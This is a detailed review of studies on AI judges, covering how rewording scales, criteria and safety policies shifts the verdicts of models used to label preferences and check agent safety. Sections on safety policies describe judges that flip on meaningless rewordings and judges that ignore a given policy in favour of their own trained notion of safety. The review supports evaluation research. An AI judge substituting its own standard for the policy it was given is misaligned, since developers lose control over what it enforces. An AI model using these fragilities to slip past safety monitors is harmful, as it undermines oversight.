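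Subasic and colleagues support their baseline with two earlier studies of annotation guidelines. The first, *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, 2014), does not contain the experiment they attribute to it. They say it showed that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, the result mentioned earlier as a sign that careful paraphrases might change the correct verdict on some items.

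Benikova and colleagues had annotators mark the names of people, places and organizations in a collection of German sentences. A first group of four worked with draft guidelines and met to discuss misunderstandings. The researchers then clarified the rules and added more detailed examples, and a new group of three received only the improved text. Average kappa was 0.63 in the first group and 0.74 in the second. The first group annotated 120 sentences an hour and the second 180.

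Agreement therefore rose after the researchers had changed both the content of the guidelines and the people using them. The result shows that clearer rules help annotators agree. It doesn't show how paraphrases that keep the same rules affect agreement, so the suggestion that rewording lowers agreement among people by about 0.09 loses its main support. The second citation, which Subasic and colleagues use for a fall of about 0.11, is to a 2005 paper by Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie on annotating opinions and emotions. Given the error in the first citation, that figure needs checking against the original paper before anyone uses it as a benchmark for AI judges.

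### Why the two sets of results look so far apart

*JudgeSense* reports a loss of 4.5 points on choices between two responses, and Subasic and colleagues report that kappa falls by about half. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the two studies measured the effect of rewording.

A judge that rates on a five-point scale has more ways to contradict itself than one that chooses between two answers. *JudgeSense* tested this by converting its coherence ratings into two levels, with 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, which was still the largest of the four tasks but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the original ratings that changed had moved by only one step on the scale. Dividing the scale somewhere else would remove a different share of the effect.

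A judge's probabilities can also shift a long way without changing which of two options it picks. The small losses on preference and relevance could therefore mean that rewording has little effect on judges comparing two texts, or that it has a larger effect that a two-way choice doesn't show. Neither experiment recorded probabilities, so the results don't show how much soft labels would change.

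Coherence ratings may also be unstable because the task is poorly defined. The best judge matched the human rating on only 45.2% of summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. The human ratings were rounded averages of three annotators' scores.

The second difference is between raw agreement and kappa. Suppose a judge agrees with itself on 98% of items when the instruction is repeated and on 93.5% when it is reworded. Kappa falls from 0.96 to 0.87 if the judge splits its verdicts evenly, but from 0.79 to 0.32 if it answers yes to 95% of items. Questions such as whether a response is understandable may well get mostly yes answers, because most responses from modern models are understandable. On such a question, kappa can be near 0.3 even when very few verdicts change.

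A statistic that requires all verdicts to match will look worse for five wordings than for two, even when each wording changes verdicts equally often. If each wording independently departs from a judge's usual verdict on 3% of yes-or-no items, two wordings disagree on 5.8% of them, but at least one of five departs on about 14%. Fleiss' kappa is based on agreement between pairs of verdicts, so adding wordings doesn't automatically lower it. It falls only if the verdicts from the added wordings differ more from the rest.

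That may have happened here. The *JudgeSense* instructions shown above differ by a few words in a one-line question. Subasic and colleagues' paraphrases also vary in the role they give the judge, the layout of the criteria, the amount of introductory explanation and the strictness of the required format. Some of these changes are only borderline equivalent, because an instruction that labels each point of a scale gives the judge more information than one that just asks for a score from 1 to 5.

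A rough conversion suggests that a real difference remains after these adjustments. The median judge in *JudgeSense* gave the same coherence rating under both instructions 76% of the time. Chance agreement would be between 20% and 35%, depending on how evenly judges used the five ratings, which gives a kappa between 0.63 and 0.70. Subasic and colleagues found kappas of 0.47 for correctness and 0.39 for similarity of content, both also rated from 1 to 5. Their study used more varied paraphrases, older models and different texts, each of which could explain part of the gap.

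For a developer who wants preference labels, *JudgeSense* is the closer match, since one of its tasks is choosing between two responses. *JudgeSense* also cites a less reassuring experiment by Yagubyan, which repeated each evaluation fifty times and found that equivalent templates changed the majority verdict on a quarter of questions. Taking the majority of fifty runs removes nearly all sampling noise unless the judge is almost evenly split. But the experiment covered only two judges from one provider, and a very small shift in probability can change the majority verdict of an evenly split judge.

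### Turning the scale upside down

A rating scale can be reworded without changing its criteria, by changing which number stands for which description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the scores back by subtracting each from 6, so a 2 on the reversed scale became a 4. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same ratings as before. As in *JudgeSense*, the researchers measured the loss of agreement relative to each judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs.

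They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, all at temperature 0. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them. The table shows the loss in percentage points for six of the judges, with the range of each judge's repeat agreement across the benchmarks. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale and the other benchmarks used a five-point scale, so its losses are not comparable with the rest.

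| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 91–98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 | 77–94% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 70–83% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 64–87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 64–83% |
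| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 73–89% |

The two judges that lost the most were also the most consistent when repeating the same judgments. The others may follow the descriptions better, or their noise may hide some of the effect. GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B all have repeat agreement below 90% on every benchmark, so by the standard in *JudgeSense*, their small losses would not count as evidence of stability.

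Gemma 4 31B's stability under one kind of rewording did not carry over to another. In *JudgeSense*, it lost 0.4 points when choosing between two responses and 11.0 when rating the coherence of SummEval summaries, both smaller losses than the average judge's. It lost 16.9 points on SummEval when the numbers were reversed, although that test also covered consistency and relevance.

The reversed scale is strictly equivalent to the original, because every rating on one corresponds to exactly one rating on the other. But it is unusual, since high numbers mean better in most ratings that people write, and a judge may revert to that convention. Reversing the scale is more like Hwang and colleagues' reversed questions than like swapping in a synonym, and developers are unlikely to do it by accident. The losses are best read as a measure of how strongly a judge associates high numbers with quality,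 regardless of the rubric.

That association can reverse a preference label that a developer derives from separate ratings. Suppose 1 is the best score on a five-point scale, and the judge should give answer A a 2 and answer B a 3. If the judge reverts to the usual convention, it might give A a 4 and B a 3. When the developer converts these scores so that higher is better, A gets a 2 and B gets a 3, so the label favors B, the worse answer. If the judge uses the scale correctly but rates both answers one level more harshly, the label still favors A.

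## Rewording the policy, and judges that disregard it

A judge told only to pick the better answer has to decide what "better" means. A policy defines it in writing, so of the changes researchers have tested, rewording a policy is the closest to rewording a principle. Weng and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on rewording a policy.

### Five rewrites of a safety policy

The base policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour by an AI agent: assisting with illegal activity, facilitating fraud, giving instructions that enable harm, sharing user data beyond what the user authorized, failing to refuse a clearly unethical request, and taking a consequential action the user did not verify. The judge receives the policy and a record of what an agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a short rationale.

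Of the 500 records, 300 came from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, another collection with human labels. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, with usable results for 245. These four are small, inexpensive models, the kind developers use for automated safety checks. Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, on 200 records.

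A language model wrote five new versions of the policy for each record, one of each kind in the table. The first three kinds are the certified equivalents, and the other two are meant to change the meaning slightly. The figures are excess flip rates in percentage points, except in the last row.

| Rewrite | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
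| Passive voice or reordered clauses | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Synonyms | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.8 | −1.5 |
| Exception moved to the front | 2.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 6.6 | −0.8 |
| *All three equivalents* | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| "Should avoid" for "must not" | 1.0 | 4.9 | −2.5 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Safe behaviour described first | 0.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Repeat noise (%) | 6.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |

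For the three equivalent rewordings together, the small judges show an excess of 1.1 to 7.6 points, and only Gemini 3 Flash is above the five-point limit that Weng and colleagues set in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol shows no excess. But with 200 records and that much repeat noise, the test could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

Of the three equivalent rewrites, substituting synonyms had the smallest effect on every judge. Changes to the policy's structure had larger effects. Moving the exception changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its noise (95% interval 3.2 to 14.6). The figure for Gemini 3 Flash was higher, at 10.4%, when the clauses were passive or in a different order, although Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the maximum and describe moving the exception as the worst rewrite for all three judges with a significant effect.

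Gemini 3 Flash also gave a malformed reply to the reworded policy in 153 of the 735 comparisons with equivalent rewrites on its usable records. Weng and colleagues left these out of the 7.6-point excess. Counting each one as a flip raises the excess to 26.6 points.

The number of certified rewrites is unclear. Weng and colleagues state that annotators certified every equivalent rewrite in the main analysis, but they describe annotating 500 pairs, including some with the two kinds of rewrite that change the meaning. Three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 records would total 1,500. If annotators checked only a sample, a few unnoticed changes of meaning may have contributed to the flips.

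Replacing words in the policy with synonyms can change a judge's verdict, as two cases show. In the first, an agent republished public-health material from a website. Human labellers considered this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed in all three runs with the original policy and with the passive version. It called the behaviour unsafe when the policy used synonyms and when the exception came first, citing copyright both times. In the second, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku 4.5 called this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from".

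Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges have memorised policy templates that link certain phrases to certain verdicts. The evidence for this is weak. Each judge ran only once on each rewrite, so a single flip could be noise, and a judge's written rationale may not reveal what caused its verdict. The synonyms also shifted the verdicts in the two cases in opposite directions, so "prohibited" does not simply make a policy seem stricter.

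The judges mostly flipped on different records. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the records where at least one did. If some records were simply unclear, all the judges should have flipped on the same ones.

Text that adds nothing to the rules can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added a version number and a note about the policy's last review, the small judges flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts. These rates include repeat noise, which may account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's 10.5%. The direction of the flips is more informative. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe, possibly because official-looking text makes a policy seem stricter.

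### From a strict policy to a lenient one

To check that the judges responded to the policy's content, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same six categories. Under the strict version, sharing any user data is unsafe unless the user has explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, sharing is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. When in doubt, a judge using the strict version must answer "unsafe", while one using the lenient version should lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

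Each judge applied both versions to 200 ASSEBench records. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. Weng and colleagues did not break down GPT-5.6 Sol's result in this way.

| Judge | All records | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
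| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 516 flips, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as expected when a policy becomes more lenient. Random noise would almost never produce this pattern, so all five judges were responding to the change.

It is less certain that the judges responded correctly. People gave the clear records the same label under a strict standard and a lenient one, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 68% of them. The human standards were not identical to the two policies, so some of these changes may be right. Still, a judge that applied a threshold to each case should change its verdict mostly on borderline cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed almost as many clear verdicts as ambiguous ones. Checking the direction of the flips can't reveal this problem, because a judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one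 would always flip in the right direction.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to real changes of content and to meaningless restructuring with "comparable strength". That is hard to reconcile with flip rates of 32% to 71% for changes of content and an excess of at most about 10 points for restructuring. The two rewrites that slightly change the meaning are better evidence for their view. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" affected DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts less than moving the exception did, although only the change to "should avoid" weakens the rule. This comparison is imperfect, because some of the rewrites meant to change the meaning may not have done so.

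### Flips on clear records

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it happens on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite. For the four small judges, such flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips under the five rewrites. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because one of the rewrites puts an exception first, which may draw attention to one obligation. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%.

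These shares depend heavily on the design of the test. Two thirds of the ASSEBench records that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged for the rewrites were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If its flips had been scattered evenly over records and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would have been unreasonable. The actual share was 43%, so its flips did not concentrate on ambiguous records or on rewrites that changed the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same mixture of records and had a share of 31%, which suggests that its flips did concentrate there to some extent. Without the rewrite that moved the exception, the share expected from evenly scattered flips falls to 2/3 × 2/4 = 33%, so the range would have dropped somewhat even if that rewrite had been no worse than the others.

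The shares of flips that count as unreasonable also include noise that appears when the same prompt is repeated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 31% of flips count as unreasonable, even though rewording caused no more flips than repeating the prompt did. Those unreasonable flips show that the model is unreliable on some clear records, but they don't show that the wording is responsible.

This matters for the *Policy Invariance Score*, which Weng and colleagues propose as a summary of a judge's reliability:

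score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × *E* + 0.3 × (1 − *R*) + 0.3 × *U*)

Here *E* is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and *U* is the unreasonable share. Negative values of *E* and negative scores count as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol has *E* = 0, *R* = 1 and *U* = 0.31, which gives it a score of 0.54 and the label "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini has a slightly higher *E* but scores 0.70 because its *U* is only 0.18. A judge that flipped only once in the whole test would score 0 if that flip was on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite, because *U* would be 1.

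The separate components are more useful than the score. One of them, the excess flip rate on clear records, corrects for noise and does not depend on how many flips occurred on other records. It was significantly above zero for all four small judges, reaching 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

### The same judges under other conditions

Weng and colleagues repeated the test three times. First, they reran the original policy later. They then wrote a second policy based on ASSEBench's own categories of behaviour, with 750 new rewrites that annotators checked individually. Finally, they applied the original policy to 150 longer records from a third collection, ATBench. The table shows the excess flip rate, in percentage points, for the three equivalents together.

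| Judge | First test | Later test | Second policy | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive judge under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had looked about as sensitive as DeepSeek-V3.2 under the first policy, had almost no excess under the second. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's results to choose a stable judge and has to test candidates with the policy they will use.

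In the later test, Gemini 3 Flash's excess fell by more than half even though the policy was the same, and its figure for passive or reordered clauses dropped from 10.4 to 2.1. Weng and colleagues point out that a provider may have updated a model between the two dates. Chance may also have played a part. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 gave similar results throughout. Under the second policy, as under the first, moving the exception changed more of its verdicts than the other equivalent rewordings did.

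The sixteen figures in the table average about 2.9 points, which is a rough guide to how much an equivalent rewording of a short safety policy affects a small judge. Weng and colleagues have not tested policies with hundreds of clauses, where an exception could be much further from the rule it modifies.

### From safety verdicts to preference labels

Each of these verdicts is about a single record, while a preference label compares two answers. If a rewording makes a judge slightly stricter, the judge will change its verdict on some borderline records from safe to unsafe, but a preference label may well stay the same, as it does when all ratings shift by the same amount.

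Other effects could be larger in a comparison. An exception may apply to only one answer, so a judge that gives it too much weight would favour one side. Training data also contains many close comparisons, which flip easily. The best available clue is that *JudgeSense* found similar losses from rewording instructions when judges chose between two responses and when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on factual accuracy. This gives some reason to expect effects of the same order from rewording principles, but nobody has confirmed it.

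### The order of criteria

Some policies give the judge several criteria at once. Unless the text assigns priorities, reordering the criteria keeps both the words and the meaning the same. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reordering on six open models from the gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models rated stories on six criteria and summaries on four, using a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position.

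They then tested whether each judge's score for each criterion depended on the criterion's position, and it did in 58 of 60 cases. A criterion's average score was 0.21 to 0.53 points higher in its best position than in its worst, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest single gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5 9B rating summaries. Comparing the best and worst of several positions always exaggerates the gap somewhat, but chance alone would not make nearly every test significant.

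The prompt's format may explain part of this. Judges had to score the criteria "in this order", one per line, so they had already written the earlier scores when they gave each later one. A high coherence score could raise the fluency score below it. If so, the effect would be weaker when a judge gives one overall verdict.

Two Constitutional AI principles name the same three qualities in different orders, so it matters whether a judge gives more weight to the quality named first. Xu and colleagues measured a separate score for each quality, and their results don't show whether a judge does this when choosing between two letters to a landlord.

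In a related experiment, the researchers kept a single criterion and changed the order in which the prompt listed the five possible scores. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time across all the orders. Gemma 3 27B chose the last position for 31% of summaries and the first for 12%, while gpt-oss-20B favored the first. When the researchers averaged scores over ten different orders instead of ten runs of the usual order, the highest-scoring of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

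This range probably overstates how often a developer's labels would reverse. At temperature 0, ten runs of the same order give nearly the same whole number, so several answers may tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break these ties. Even gpt-oss-120B, which had hardly any position bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### When the criterion is reversed

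A judge that ignores its principle never flips when the principle is reworded, so its excess flip rate is zero, the same as an ideal judge's. One way to tell them apart is to reverse the principle and see whether the verdict reverses too.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a judge with original and reversed criteria from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with specific criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations, each with one answer from a Gemma model and one from a Llama model. A third model rewrote each criterion to require the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, then decided whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

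The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for the Gemma answers and 32.2% for the Llama answers. Nearly all the other cases had the same form:

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma answers | Llama answers |
|---|---|---|
| Met one and failed the other | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Failed both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Met both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

A judge that says "not met" to almost everything would produce this pattern. So would a criterion and its reverse that can both be false. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct starting dose" and "gives an incorrect starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues describe their manual check only in general terms, so it is hard to know how many criteria had this problem. It is harder to excuse a judge for marking both a criterion and its reverse as met, but few answers were marked that way.

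A second test suggests that this judge also struggles when the criterion stays the same. The researchers had a model write one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge accepted the good answer and rejected the bad one in 38% of 493 such pairs, did the opposite in 18%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. A judge this weak may fail to respond to a reversed criterion because it can't tell whether an answer meets any criterion.

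Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the answer. On verdicts held back from training, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.50. The judge may be reacting to how a criterion sounds, but some criteria are also harder to meet, and a classifier could learn to recognise them even if every verdict were correct.

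The experiment tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, and did not measure how often its labels changed when the same query was repeated. The researchers list a temperature of 1 for all model queries, so some of the reversals may be random. The result shows that an unresponsive judge is possible, but it provides little evidence about how common such judges are among larger models.

### Judges that apply their own idea of safety

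*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from tests of thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks. One dataset contains 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded each request's sensitive topic and how serious the request was, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under policies the annotators had never seen.

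The base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It treats neutral information about most of these as safe. One variant classifies all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. A stricter variant classifies any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for support services for people who self-harm.

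Across the collection, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Their accuracy, measured against the correct verdicts for each policy, fell by up to 15 percentage points. With the policy removed entirely, average accuracy stayed within two points of the base result. The judges apparently learned a standard close to the base policy in training and kept applying it when the text required something else.

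The same judges looked robust in an ordinary rewording test. A language model rewrote the prompt template in three different styles, keeping the definitions of the categories, and most judges' accuracy stayed nearly constant. The test is weak because accuracy can stay stable when flipped labels cancel out, and because it left the definitions, the part that mattered most, unchanged. But a developer who saw such a result could mistake a judge's own fixed standard for faithful application of the policy.

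Two further experiments suggest that the judges could understand the unfamiliar policies. In the first, Alloula and colleagues used a policy that declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges classified the test items correctly, although the Claude models misclassified 15% to 35% of the items that were harmful by ordinary standards but safe under this policy. In the second, the researchers returned to the five original topics but asked the judge to sort requests into "A" and "B", without mentioning safety. This barely affected performance with the base policy, but with the two variants the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before.

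Calling the categories "A" and "B" doesn't change the required classification, so this is close to an equivalent rewording. A developer who tested it only on the base policy would have found little effect, because the effect appeared when the policy differed from what the judge would have decided anyway. The new prompt also stated the rule for each topic more directly, with one line for each category, so removing the word "unsafe" may not fully explain the effect.

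Differences between the policies probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the strict-to-lenient test, in which judges changed up to 71% of their verdicts. Weng and colleagues gave their judges two opposite instructions about which verdict to give in doubtful cases. Alloula and colleagues changed what counted as unsafe, sometimes in ways that contradicted common safety training. Their judges also had to answer without explaining their verdicts, and they read short requests instead of records of an agent's actions. A judge may readily become stricter or more lenient when told to, but still disregard a rule that contradicts its training about a particular topic.

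### A two-sided requirement

Weng and colleagues argue that a valid test of a judge must check both that its verdicts stay the same under an equivalent policy and that they change when the policy's content changes. The strict-to-lenient results show that checking only the direction of that change is not enough, because a judge can shift its verdicts in the right direction but on the wrong items.

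A stricter test needs a changed principle and a record of which labels should change as a result. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers, and people determine that the new principle requires a different label on 150 of them. The developer can then measure the excess flip rate under an equivalent wording, the share of the 150 labels that change as required, and the share of the other 850 that change without reason. After subtracting repeat noise, all three are zero for a judge that ignores the principle. A judge that overreacts changes most of the 150 labels as required, but also changes many of the other 850. A judge that applies the principle changes most of the 150 and few of the 850, and its excess flip rate under an equivalent wording is close to zero.

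No experiment discussed here reports all of these together. Weng and colleagues had rewordings certified as equivalent, but no correct verdict for each record under their strict and lenient policies. Alloula and colleagues had the correct verdicts but did not test rewordings that kept the meaning of the definitions.

For preference labels, reversing the principle is an easy way to test the second side. If a judge prefers answer A when asked for the less harmful one, it should prefer B when asked for the more harmful one, unless the two are equally harmful. This comparison avoids the problem of contraries in the HealthBench test, because one of two unequally harmful answers must be the more harmful. A judge that chooses the better-written answer under both principles is using some other standard.

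### Constitutional principles

A limited search found no experiment that counts how many preference labels change when the principles of a constitution are paraphrased and the same pairs of answers are relabeled under each paraphrase. It found none for prompted judges or for reward models that take a principle as part of their input, though such a test may exist.

The nearest proposal, from Ghafouri and colleagues, is to show people pairs of equivalent principles and see whether they endorse both to the same degree. Their example is being honest and not deceiving users, which are equivalent only on a narrow reading of "honest". They also doubt that endorsing such abstract statements always reflects considered values, since most people will agree that an AI should be helpful without having thought about it. Their test would help decide which principles belong in a constitution, but would not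 show how an AI judge uses them.

The missing experiment would be fairly small. A judge would label 500 pairs of answers seven times under each of sixteen principles, with three runs of the original wording, one of each of three certified paraphrases, and one of a reversed version. That makes 500 × 16 × 7 = 56,000 comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders doubles this to 112,000, still well below the number of harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues labelled in 2022. Five hundred pairs per principle would also be about enough to detect an excess of three points when repeat noise is 5%. The most work would be in having people certify the 48 paraphrases, each only a sentence or two long.

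## Wording variance compared with disagreement about content

Rewording a principle usually changes fewer labels than replacing the judge, asking a different person, or changing what the principle requires. For the small judges that Weng and colleagues tested, an equivalent rewording of a safety policy changed about 3% of verdicts, beyond the changes expected from rerunning the same wording. Two judges applying the same wording gave different verdicts on 12.5% to 36.7% of records.

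The size of the gap depends on what counts as disagreement about content. People can disagree about which of two answers is better, models can read one principle differently, and two principles can require different things. The available experiments measured these separately and mostly on different items, so any ratio between them is rough.

### People who disagree about an answer

The preference items in *JudgeSense* can be used to compare disagreement between people with the effect of rewording on the same pairs of answers. About a quarter of the items had a majority vote that was not unanimous. The closest such vote is two to one, where two of the three possible pairs of voters disagree. Two voters picked at random therefore disagree on at most 0.25 × 2/3, or about 17%, of the items. Rewording the instruction lowered the judges' agreement on the preference items by 4.5 points, so people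 disagreed with one another up to about four times as often as rewording changed a judge's choice.

The true ratio could be closer to two. If the divided votes were typically five to one, only a third of voter pairs would disagree, and the overall disagreement rate would be about 8%. Human disagreement and the loss from rewording are both probably higher in ordinary training data.

Exact agreement between people is lower when they give ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected human ratings of essays, dialogues and long answers from public benchmarks. In the six datasets where several people had rated each text on an ordered scale, a rater matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time. A scale offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two answers, so these figures can't be compared with the 17%.

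None of these human figures excludes repeat noise, because nobody asked the same people again. As with the human baseline of Subasic and colleagues, some of the disagreement may come from people who would have answered differently on another day. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from people who find more than one rating acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), whose work Weng and colleagues cite, study this "rating indeterminacy" and record a set of ratings from each person instead of one. Two people who would both accept either answer will differ half the time if each picks one at random.

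Judges also disagree with human choices. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had 17 models vote on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public chooses between two models' answers. The panel's majority vote differed from the human choice 34% of the time. Part of that gap is probably error rather than a difference in values, because a panel of the same size got 23% of items wrong on MMLU, a knowledge test with an answer key. Even so, a panel could give identical labels under every wording of an instruction and still disagree with about a third of the human choices those labels are meant to represent.

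### Models that read one principle differently

The agreement rates mentioned earlier, about 73% between models and 81% within one model, come from sixty principles that language models had proposed to explain human preferences. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply each one to pairs of answers from three datasets. (The paper's text gives 73.0% agreement between models for these principles, but its detailed results give 72.2% and assign 73.0% to a refined set.)

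A single model changes 19.5% of its votes between runs. Subtracting this noise leaves 8.3 points for the change of model, with a margin of error of about 4 points. At this noise level, the formula used earlier for wording gives 0.083 / (1 − 2 × 0.195), so changing the model alone would reverse about 14% of votes.

GPT-5.4-nano, a weak model, accounts for much of the disagreement. The five pairings that include it average 66% agreement, and the other ten average 75%. A weak model may disagree because it fails to identify which answer satisfies the principle, rather than because it interprets the principle differently.

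Making principles clearer had little effect on agreement. Clifford and colleagues showed a model examples where weak principles had succeeded and failed, then had it rewrite them. The new versions often contained explicit exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". Agreement on the better answer rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The exceptions may have removed some ambiguity while giving the models more conditions to interpret.

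Weng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they measured the effects of rewording and differences between judges with one policy and largely the same records. They took the majority of three runs as each judge's verdict, which removes much of the noise. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 disagreed with one another on 13.7% of records on average, and their excess flip rates under equivalent rewordings averaged 2.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the other three on 31.4% of records, and its excess flip rate was 7.6 points. In both cases, replacing the judge changed four or five times as many verdicts as rewording the policy.

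However, disagreement between models is a poor substitute for disagreement between people. The table shows quadratic weighted kappas from Rao and Callison-Burch for four judges: three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text.

| Texts rated | Between judges | Judge and human label | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
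| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies, Topical-Chat (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies, PersonaChat (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in every row, and in all but the first they also agreed more than the human raters did. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A developer who estimates disagreement about content by swapping one model for another will therefore miss much of the disagreement among people.

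The judges and the human raters also worked from different texts. All the judges read the same rubrics, which Rao and Callison-Burch had prepared, while the raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. The judges mostly gave lower ratings than people did, which could happen if the raters shared conventions missing from the rubrics. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the judges and the raters applied different principles.

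### One list of principles, combined in two ways

A constitution usually contains several principles, and they can favour different answers. In the landlord example, a helpfulness principle might favour the blunt letter and a harmlessness principle the courteous one. Someone or something has to decide which principle matters more.

Clifford and colleagues tested how much that decision affects the labels. They selected thirty principles for each combination of dataset and model, then used them to produce labels in several ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In another, each principle counted as one vote, and the answer with more votes won. These two methods gave the same answer 73.4% of the time. A third method, which used the applicable principle that had been most accurate in training, gave the same answer as the language model 71.0% of the time.

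The different choices hardly affected how well the labels matched human preferences. The language model reproduced 64.5% of the human labels and the vote count 60.7%. Two methods with those accuracies would agree 53% of the time if their errors were unrelated and could agree up to 96% if their errors overlapped. Refining the principles raised agreement between the methods to 78.4%, probably because it left fewer gaps for the language model to fill with its own judgement.

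The experiment did not measure how much the final labels vary when the same labeling is repeated. If these labels were as noisy as the votes on single principles, only about 7 of the 26.6 points of disagreement would come from the method. The method's true share is probably larger, because counting many votes averages out some of the noise.

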